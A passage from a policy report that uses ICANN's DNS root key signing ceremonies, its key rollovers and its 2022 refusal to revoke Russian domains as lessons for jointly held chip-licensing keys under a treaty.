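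Coordinating all this takes effort. In LACNIC's *DNS root key signing*, an officer described a 2025 ceremony as the first in two years to follow the script without exceptions. ICANN planned to replace the root key every three years. It first did so in 2018, but the pandemic and a change of security devices delayed the second replacement until 11 October 2026. ICANN said the second replacement went as planned, though it had received reports of problems on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain-name registry.

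The ceremonies show that people from many countries can guard a key together for sixteen years. Foreign officers make secret misuse much harder, since several of them would have to take part or fail to notice. But both sites are in the United States, and foreign witnesses could not stop the US government from seizing the equipment. States that jointly held a licensing key would therefore want to keep their shares of it on their own territory.

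The officers also rarely have a political reason to refuse, because almost everyone wants internet names to work. In 2022, after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains. ICANN declined, saying its role was technical and did not include punishing countries. If the officers had represented governments, Ukraine's allies could have tried to use the next ceremony to force ICANN to agree. The holders of a chip-licensing key would face such demands at every licence renewal, so a treaty should state the only grounds on which they may refuse.
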